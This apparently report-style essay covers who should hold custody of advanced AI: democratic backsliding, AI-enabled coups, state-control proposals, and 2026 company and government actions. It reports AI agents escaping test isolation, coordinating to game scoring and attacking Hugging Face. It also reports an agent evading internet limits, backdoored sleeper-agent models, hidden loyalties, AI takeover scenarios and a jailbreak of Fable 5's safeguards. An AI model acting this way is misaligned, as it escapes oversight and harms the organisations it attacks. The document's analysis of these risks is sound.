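Most nuclear-armed states are not democracies. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes China and North Korea as closed autocracies, and Russia, India and Pakistan as electoral autocracies, which hold elections that fall short of democratic standards. The report comes from V-Dem, a Swedish-based project that draws on more than 4,200 experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index scores countries from 0 to 1 based on the fairness of elections, civil liberties, and how well courts and legislatures restrain the executive.

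The other four are democracies, though three have declined. Israel lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2023 and is now an electoral democracy, with weaker limits on the government. The V-Dem Institute counts the United Kingdom and the United States among the countries newly moving towards autocracy. The American democracy score fell by 24 per cent in 2025, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st out of 179, according to *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year*. Nord and colleagues no longer class it as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for more than fifty years.

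The part of the American score that fell furthest was Congress's ability to restrain the president, which lost a third of its value in 2025 and reached its lowest point in over a century. This matters for custody because Congress funds the weapons, investigates accidents and protects people who report problems. The electoral part of the score didn't fall, but the experts reassess most of it only in election years, so it could hardly have changed in 2025.

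Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators published a commentary in the same report. They stand by the data but think some of the conclusions are overstated, particularly those about the extent of the global decline. They object to weighting averages by population, which lets large countries such as India and the United States drive much of the trend. This objection matters less here, since the question concerns only a few countries. The American decline was unusually fast but not unusually large. The Nation (2026) reports that it ranked fourth in size, behind Hungary, Serbia and India.

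Democratic decline makes it harder for outsiders to correct a government's mistakes over time. It doesn't change the American procedure for launching nuclear weapons, because presidents have never needed Congress's permission to order a launch. V-Dem doesn't measure how well countries look after their weapons, so a low score doesn't show that an arsenal is unsafe.

### How AI could make accomplices unnecessary

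Nuclear weapons already let one person do enormous harm with the help of relatively few others. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country.

The summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators currently rely on others, because military force needs soldiers and government needs civil servants. If enough of those people refuse, the ruler is powerless.

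In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag lawmakers out. Parliament voted within three hours to end martial law. Machines under Yoon's sole control might have cleared the building before the vote.

The fewer people a plot needs, the more likely it is that all of them will go along with it. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each has an 80 per cent chance of taking part. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 take part is about 1 per cent. If AI replaces 17 of them, the chance that the other three all take part is 51 per cent. Real officers don't decide independently, because each watches what the others do. Once a plot seems to be winning, the rest may join it, so human refusal is a weaker check than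 the 1 per cent suggests. About half of the coup attempts since 1950 in Powell and Thyne's count succeeded.

Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and breaking into computers. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names the likeliest plotters as heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and adds that such coups could happen even in established democracies. The report identifies three risk factors:

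- **Loyalty to one leader.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey him rather than the law.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve him while it appeared to serve everyone. If governments and armies then adopted the model, he could use it against them. The model might also pass its hidden loyalty on to later models that it helped to build.
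- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves, either because one project was far ahead of the others or because a few people controlled the leading project.

Experiments suggest that secret loyalties are technically plausible. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But training a model to follow a simple habit is far from building one that could plan a coup and hide the plan.

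Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, let independent experts check it for secret loyalties, and build security that even senior executives can't bypass. They also want several independent groups to have access to the strongest systems. They say governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to seize power. They would avoid putting all advanced AI into a single project unless other dangers made that necessary.

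Some of these measures conflict with other parts of good custody. Wider access makes exclusive control less likely but gives more people the chance to steal the model or leak its secrets. Training an AI to refuse unlawful orders creates another version of the always/never dilemma, since a system that can refuse to help with a coup may also refuse a valid order in an emergency. Somebody must also define what counts as a coup, which is hard when both sides of a disputed election may claim to be defending the constitution. Whoever writes the AI's instructions could settle such a dispute in advance.

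Sceptics can also object that the plot requires many things to happen: AI must become good enough, armies must hand over much of their force to it, and rivals must fail to use their own AI to resist. A country could prevent this by keeping people in charge of its weapons. But armies fear falling behind one another, and each step towards automation may look harmless by itself. The plot may also require less automation than sceptics assume, because a head of state may need only enough machines under their control to hold the capital for a night.

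A comment on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* argues that if an AI took over a country and handed power to the person who had asked for it, that would be some evidence that AI does as people tell it. But the plotter would have to trust the AI to carry out the takeover and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control, so an AI with aims of its own could take power for itself. The risk makes a coup less attractive to a careful plotter, but more dangerous for everyone if a reckless one tries it.

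### When stability protects capture

Capturing an institution is worth more when the institution lasts. The Civil Aeronautics Board opened in 1938, and Stigler noted in 1971 that it had not allowed a single new trunk airline since. Congress opened the market in 1978. American democracy was stable throughout those forty years, so no change of regime disrupted the arrangement. But Congress was able to end it by passing a law, which suggests that a regime can last without preserving every arrangement within it.

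Elections can also interrupt capture by rulers, so for this purpose it helps if governments are easy to remove. Nord and colleagues report that about 70 per cent of recent episodes of democratic decline have reversed, usually around the end of the first electoral cycle. South Korea, which they classed as autocratising a year earlier, is now close to being classed as democratising.

Once a ruler can no longer lose an election, a government's durability becomes a drawback. If his regime has a 5 per cent chance of falling each year, it has an even chance of ending within about 14 years. With a 0.5 per cent chance, as in the earlier examples of stable states, the same period is about 138 years. Dictatorships often end when officers turn on the ruler or soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, and an AI army loyal to one person would remove both possibilities.

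AI could also weaken Olson's reason to trust a secure ruler. In Olson's account, a bandit king protects his subjects because he lives off what they produce. If AI systems did most of the work, the king could be just as secure and rich with much less reason to keep his subjects safe.

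## Proposals to put advanced AI under state control, and the objections

Plans for state control of AI range from merging all private laboratories into a government one to taking a half share in companies that otherwise carry on as before. They differ in who would own the AI, who would decide what to build and who could stop the work.

### One national project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting that the American government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to decide that AGI was too important to national security to leave to start-ups, and the leading companies to join more or less voluntarily. The companies might stay formally in private hands, as Lockheed Martin does while building fighter aircraft for the Pentagon. Later that year a commission that advises Congress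 on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. No government had publicly taken over AGI development by late 2026, though the dates in Aschenbrenner's forecast had not yet passed.

Hastings-Woodhouse works out what such a project would need to be safe, without taking a view on whether it is a good idea. The government would control development directly, but it might not have to buy the companies. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct scarce supplies and make firms put government orders first. The government might therefore claim so many chips that nobody else could train an advanced model. She notes that people dispute whether this is feasible.

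A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or reject key decisions, such as training a new model or giving an AI system wider permissions. At set checkpoints, the staff would have to show that the next stage was safe. Both the technical staff and the leadership could call an emergency pause. Anyone who thought the project was becoming dangerous could object anonymously through a representative, and managers would have to record and resolve the complaint. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to reach the president. In its first year, that system cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

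The board is a serious answer to the problem of a government inspecting itself, but a president could weaken it without changing the law. When Trump dismissed inspectors general in 2025, their offices kept their legal powers. A president could likewise leave an AI board's veto in place and replace the people who might use it.

### Control without ownership

Under soft nationalisation, companies keep their shareholders and managers while the government gradually gains more say, without any founding decision. The government might first require reports, then place inspectors in the laboratories, then require permission for large training runs, and finally choose the executives. The American government went that far in September 2008, when it took control of two huge mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and replaced their chief executives. Private investors could still trade the shares.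 The government meant the arrangement to be temporary but still controlled both companies in 2025.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a milder form of state control that already applies to American weapons makers. The government typically owns no shares in them, but it is their main customer, limits what they can share with foreigners, vets their staff and stations its own employees in their plants.

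Altman seems to expect something similar for AI. After remarking in March 2026 that a government project might be better, he added "I obviously don't know" and said that it didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory, according to Futurism. But Cassel's *Sam Altman wonders* quotes him as calling a close partnership between governments and AI companies "super important". His advice isn't neutral, because he runs a company that would benefit from such a partnership.

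Some people want governments to hold a "golden share", which would let them veto a company's decisions when public safety is at risk. Kim mentions this idea in *Why we need a TVA for AI* and takes the Tennessee Valley Authority as a precedent for public control. The precedent is mixed, because the authority shut down reactors in 1985.

A government can also use its influence to weaken safeguards. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic accept its contract terms. Under shared control, the company and the government can also blame each other after an accident.

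### A partnership with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies carry out the largest training runs together, at heavily guarded sites. They would begin with a pilot project and invest more as they learned from it. Later they would bring in the remaining private projects and seek agreements with rival states.

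Belfield proposes other institutions alongside this partnership. National regulators might have to approve each large training run in advance, an international agency would check that countries had proper rules, and countries without them could not import the best chips. Outsiders could in principle stop a dangerous project this way, but the United States would lead the partnership while also regulating American developers and controlling much of the chip supply, so an international agency would have little to threaten it with. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same problem of promoting a technology and regulating it at once.

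Any coalition must also decide how to share votes. Forethought's note on world government points out that one vote per country would give each of about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country could gain power by increasing its population, and might do so very fast if AI systems counted as citizens. The note therefore favours weighted votes that don't change with population, and an agreement that the members must renegotiate after a few years.

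Forethought also prefers a coalition of democracies to one that includes every country. But countries left out might steal the model, take shortcuts on safety or even attack the data centres. It would offer them a large share of the benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. It is hard to see what would make such assurances credible if the coalition gained the overwhelming military advantage that Forethought imagines.

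### Shares for investors everywhere

Bostrom would leave AGI with one or more companies and let investors anywhere, including rival governments, buy shares. A single country might be able to buy up to 20 per cent. Each company's board would decide what to build. The host government could block a product or halt research until the company met safety standards, but it would promise not to nationalise the company. To make that promise harder to break, the company could spread its data centres over several countries, whose governments could seize them if the host broke it.

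Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American national project. He measures fairness with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population. If they shared control of a national project equally and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for ownership of the world's shares is between 0.90 and 0.92.

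Both figures describe extreme inequality, and votes may be spread even less equally than shares. In Bostrom's example, founders and other key parties might hold special shares with 1,000 votes each. If 1 per cent of shares were special and the rest had one vote each, the owners of that 1 per cent would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom chose the numbers only as an illustration and would like votes to be widely spread. But concentrated control is a real risk, since Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes.

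Bostrom also wants powerful people to own shares so that they would defend the company against seizure. But these shareholders might oppose a safety rule that cut its profits.

### Public ownership

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the American public a 50 per cent stake in each of the country's largest AI companies. Each company would pay a one-time tax in its own shares, and a seven-member commission would vote those shares. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, an annual dividend of 5 per cent could pay everyone in America more than $1,000.

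In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that the companies built their models from the work of millions of writers, artists and programmers, mostly without asking or paying them. He also wants the government to have equal representation on each company's board.

With half the votes, the public's representatives could block a proposal that needs a majority but could not pass one on their own. They could probably stop a reckless release if it came to a vote, but they would need some private support to make a company spend more on security.

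The dividend would also give the commission a conflict of interest. If the commission slowed the companies down, it might have to explain to voters why their payments had shrunk. There may be no dividend at first, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are not profitable (Fortune, 2026). Sanders replies that the public can't lose money on shares it gets for nothing.

A government can own a stake in a company without gaining any control over it. Trump has said he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, following the government's deal with the chip maker Intel, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. That deal gave the government about 10 per cent of Intel but no seat on the board.

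Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going further than Sanders. Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) does too, arguing that the government should take the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. Ackerman sees AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy men, and he suggests using the Defense Production Act to take it from them.

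The law is a serious obstacle to this. The act's powers to seize property lapsed in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from keeping control of steel mills he had seized during the Korean War, because Congress hadn't authorised the seizure. Congress could authorise the seizure of AI companies, but the American constitution requires fair payment for private property that the government takes for public use, so taxpayers might owe the companies' shareholders trillions of dollars.

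A government could buy AI companies for far less after a crash. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose this in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise argues that if taxpayers rescue the industry, they should own it. But a failing company is hard to take custody of, because its best engineers may already have left and its creditors may be trying to sell the models.

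### Fewer developers or a faster race

One argument for state control is that it could reduce the number of developers. Suppose that five American companies and one Chinese developer each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 11 per cent. If the American government merged its five companies into one project, only two developers would remain, and the chance would fall to about 4 per cent. But the merger might alarm China, and both governments might then take more risks to win. If each project's risk rose to just under 6 per cent, the benefit of the merger would disappear.

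These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much a merger would raise the risk. Companies already race each other, and a merger would at least end that race within one country. Governments can also make treaties with their rivals, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But those two countries could keep their own weapons, whereas an agreement to slow down AI would restrain the countries that signed it.

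*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a national project with three alternatives. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects current AI development to end in catastrophe unless something changes. The table gives their ratings of the risks.

| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other harmful lock-in |
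|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt AI together, then do so | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries hold AI back by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgements, and Barnett and Scher favour the first scenario, which they admit would be difficult to achieve. Someone less worried about extinction would probably rate the risk of losing control lower in every row, which would make the national project look better. Compared with light regulation, though, it would still keep the technology from terrorists and other reckless users but carry a higher risk of war and tyranny.

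On these ratings, changing the owner does not by itself reduce the risk of losing control. A national project would help only if it used its position to go more slowly. Hastings-Woodhouse wants its leaders to be ready to give up on building AGI quickly if they can't find a safe way to do it. That would be a hard decision for a government that had started the project to beat China.

### Democratic legitimacy

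If AGI gave its owner enough power to govern the world, a company would be poorly suited to own it. Forethought notes that company boards were not designed to exercise political power and have no experience of it. A company might train its AI to obey the chief executive, who could then ignore the board. Even if the board kept control, it would answer to a few large shareholders. Democratic governments have a better claim to political power and long practice in limiting it. Forethought also expects that a government would step in anyway once a company became powerful enough, and that a government project set up in a hurry would be worse than a planned one.

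But Forethought also thinks a company is less likely than a government project to become a world government by default. A state can monitor a company and use its army and police to take it over by force. Only foreign governments could restrain a national project, for example by threatening war or cutting off equipment for making chips. This is one reason Forethought prefers a project run by several governments, since the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

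A democratic country can also run a project in a very undemocratic way. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that they learned very little. Vice-President Harry Truman knew almost nothing about it until President Franklin Roosevelt died. *Democracy Report 2026* no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy, which weakens the claim that its government would be a legitimate owner of advanced AI.

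Surveys suggest that Americans don't much trust either the government or companies with AI. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly. About 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government, and 59 per cent had little or none in companies. Those are different tasks, so the three-point gap means very little.

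Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe put a more comparable question to 2,000 American adults in June 2018, asking how much confidence they had in various bodies to develop AI in the public interest. About 41 per cent had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in technology companies, compared with 26 per cent for the federal government. But 49 per cent had confidence in the US military, so people's confidence in the state evidently depends on which part of it they are asked about. The survey took place more than four years before ChatGPT was released, and opinions may have changed a lot since.

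Trust also depends on the country. In the spring of 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In India 89 per cent did, but in Greece only 22 per cent did. In the United States 44 per cent did and 47 per cent didn't. None of these questions was about who should own AI, so the answers can't show whether Americans would support nationalisation, but they suggest that a government takeover wouldn't automatically earn public trust.

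### Lost innovation and political misuse

Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, objects to every kind of nationalisation, including minority stakes. He sees competition as a way to find out which ideas work. Under public ownership, officials would decide which companies and technical approaches to support, and he expects them to choose badly. He would rather address AI's problems through taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, also opposes government stakes. Fortune (2026) reports that he blames AI executives for making the idea popular by exaggerating the dangers.

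Some supporters of state control would welcome slower innovation. But competition can also produce better safety methods, and a single project might put all its effort into a method that doesn't work. Hastings-Woodhouse would reduce this risk by giving each line of safety research its own team.

State control might not slow AI development. The Manhattan Project produced a working bomb in about three years, while the Sentinel missile is years behind schedule. Urgency probably explains much of the difference. A government that took over AI out of fear of China would be trying to repeat the Manhattan Project.

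Political misuse is a bigger worry, because so many people now get information and advice from AI. A government that controlled a popular model could change the model's answers about an election or a war. Companies can slant their models too, but customers can switch to a competitor unless the state has taken over every company. Public broadcasting suggests that the outcome depends on the rules. The BBC often annoys the British government, whereas Hungary's public broadcaster became a mouthpiece for the ruling party after 2010. An AI model would be harder to check than a broadcaster, because it gives different answers to different people in private.

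### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Since the early Cold War, governments have kept nuclear weapons out of private hands and slowed their spread. How encouraging this is for AI depends on how similar the two technologies are, and they are most similar in the equipment they require. Belfield notes that each controlled item used in nuclear programmes has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. The largest data centres are also difficult to hide because of their size and electricity use.

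This advantage may not last. A bomb will always need several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium, but better methods reduce the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability. If the number halved every year, a model that takes 32,000 chips today would take 1,000 in five years. Belfield acknowledges that his plan would be much less attractive if developers stopped needing large concentrations of chips.

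Finished models are much harder to contain than bombs because they are easy to copy. Any nationalisation would come after many companies had published the weights of capable models. Seizing every AI laboratory in the United States would not affect those copies or the developers in China.

The expertise for both the atomic bomb and AI was outside the government. In the 1940s the government paid universities and companies to build the bomb. The University of California ran Los Alamos, and the chemical company DuPont built Hanford. But physicists who wanted to work on a bomb had no commercial alternative, whereas AI researchers can choose between rich companies. American law limits most civil servants' pay to roughly $200,000 a year, while Meta reportedly offered a few researchers more than $100 million in 2025. Many AI researchers are also foreign citizens, who can't normally get an American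 security clearance.

Some AI researchers would refuse to work for the military at any salary. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and the company decided not to renew it. A national project could keep its staff by hiring through contractors, as the Manhattan Project did, but it would then depend on the companies it was supposed to replace.

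Commercial demand makes a state monopoly harder to maintain. Hardly any business needed plutonium when the American government became its only lawful owner, and the government loosened its monopoly once nuclear power looked profitable. AI is already far more useful to civilians than plutonium ever was. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. A government could try to reserve only the most advanced models for itself, but businesses would press for access to those too.

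AI also changes faster than governments are used to. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, when the country still had fewer than a dozen bombs. An AI company can replace its best model several times in a year. Bostrom argues that no set of regulations could keep up with very rapid progress, just as no rulebook could direct a military campaign. The outcome would depend heavily on the judgement of the people in charge at the time. Courts and legislatures would often be too slow to take part, which weakens the case for trusting a state because its institutions are long-lasting.

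Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is also useful for ordinary government, including for finding out who talked to a reporter. Bostrom lists policing, propaganda and intelligence analysis among the tasks that AGI could automate, besides the military roles that could help someone stage a coup. AI could also help honest inspectors, for instance by searching millions of pages for signs of a hidden accident. But in Hastings-Woodhouse's national project, an AI system with access to the staff's emails might identify who wrote an anonymous complaint from the writing style. A company could do this to its own employees as well, but a government could also use AI to watch the journalists, judges and legislators who were investigating the project, and it could have them arrested.

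## How companies and governments have handled advanced AI since 2025

Companies already have a record as custodians of advanced AI. Governments have mostly regulated it and bought it, and have recently sought shares in the companies that develop it.

### Break-ins by the companies' own agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents, systems that take actions on computers by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking abilities and had supposedly isolated them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was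 to find out how the test was scored.

OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A week is quick compared with the ten years the US Army took to learn that it was mailing live anthrax. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July.

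Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, Anadolu Agency reported. Harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems. In September the company disclosed a fourth incident. Its agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

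This resembles the accidents Perrow described. Companies test a model's hacking abilities to find out how dangerous it is, but here the tests themselves caused the damage, much as NORAD's routine line check helped cause a false alarm in 1980. The visa applications were harmless in themselves, but the agents that made them were using a government system nobody had meant them to use.

Most of these incidents are public because the companies disclosed them, so, as with reactor incidents, a high count may partly reflect honest reporting.

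### A dropped pledge and several pauses

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A promise with that exception gives the least protection in a close race, when companies are most tempted to hurry.

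Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work later that year. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of hacking ability and suspended its riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

On 20 September, after OpenAI's first pause, one of the company's agents in training got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this second pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing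 the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Shelving a nearly finished model is expensive, and no law required OpenAI to do it. Its decision is probably the best evidence so far that a company will sometimes put safety ahead of a release. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop and decides which safeguards are good enough to start again. Both companies promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside them, which could eventually let outsiders check such decisions.

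### Fifteen months of one federal policy

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The order lasted less than fifteen months, compared with about twenty-nine months for Anthropic's pledge to pause.

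A single comparison is weak evidence, and some of the work begun under Biden survived. The Trump administration kept open the institute that Biden's administration had created to test AI models, though it changed the institute's priorities and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 2026) that it had been working with the government on testing for nearly two years, which means the work continued through the change of president.

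On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that asked companies to voluntarily share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the order divided the testing among several security bodies, including the NSA, instead of giving CAISI the central role. Ten days later the government used compulsory powers against one company. In *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, Stanciuc (2026) described this as a reversal.

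### Who switched off Claude Fable 5?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone worldwide, which it saw as the only way to comply at once.

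A report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, prompted the ban. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and produced code showing how to exploit one of them.

It isn't clear how that report led to a ban. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, would neither confirm nor deny this when a congresswoman asked him. According to S&P Global (2026), he replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said such evaluations were the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department.

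Anthropic disputes that the risk was serious. It found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It also reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that the original safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had a commercial interest in defending its model, and CAISI's researchers may have reached that view only after the ban. If Anthropic's account is right, Lutnick's department stopped a model whose safeguards its own testers rated highly.

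Two weeks after the ban, the government eased it for Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a letter in which Lutnick accepted that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

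The government acted impressively fast, three days after the release, whereas regulators have spent decades getting Hanford's managers to deal with leaking tanks. But it was this fast partly because it skipped steps. Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence. Kessler told Congress that no other department had reviewed the letter and that the law required no such review. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wants Congress to set out a fair and open procedure for doing so.

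The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that giving foreigners remote access to software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the ban.

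The ban affected other companies too. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI did not want this to become the normal procedure. Sharing models with the government was still legally voluntary, but refusing had become risky. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the June order.

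### The Pentagon against Anthropic

Another department, the Pentagon, had been fighting Anthropic since February. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account from a court filing. The Pentagon started using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in March 2025 under a special set of rules. In September it demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

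Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk instead of carrying out the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act. The designation barred military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. The two measures have conflicting justifications, because compelling Anthropic to supply Claude would make sense if the armed forces couldn't do without it, while banning Claude would make sense if it were too dangerous to use.

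Hegseth made the two designations under different laws, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for its opinions, and struck down one designation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

Most of the appeals judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to refuse a task the armed forces needed. This is another case of the always/never dilemma, since an army has good reason to avoid a system that its supplier can change.

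Anthropic replies that Congress wrote the law to deal with hostile foreign suppliers. It argues that the law, as the court reads it, could apply to almost any government contractor. The Pentagon could also have bought a different model without labeling Anthropic a danger.

The case was still open in late November. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and that on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

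Anthropic's two limits would have stopped the government from using Claude to watch its own citizens, so in this dispute the company was acting as a check on the state. Nobody elected Anthropic to do that, and a company with worse motives could impose worse limits. In June, while the Pentagon's label was in force, the Commerce Department approved Mythos 5 for organisations that defend critical infrastructure, so the American government was not acting as a single custodian.

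### The accord and the task force

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a safety committee on each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. By December its main result was an agreement on hiring auditors.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to make recommendations. At its first meeting it asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological threats and control of AI models. Clayton said the meeting had also set out how to make sure companies carry out the accord, according to RedState's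 *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

Clayton wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat". He told an interviewer that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. MeriTalk reports that the force is considering a legal duty to report such incidents, though for now it can only recommend one. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the force has no durable strategy with authority from Congress. Her objection has some merit, since a later president could abolish Clayton's job as quickly as Biden's order was revoked.

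The force's membership could also cause problems. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Hegseth, whom Anthropic is suing, among the members. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair, also heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. It makes sense to include people who know the subject, but companies may hesitate to tell the force about their accidents if they expect the same officials to use the information against them.

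### Laws, testers and a hotline

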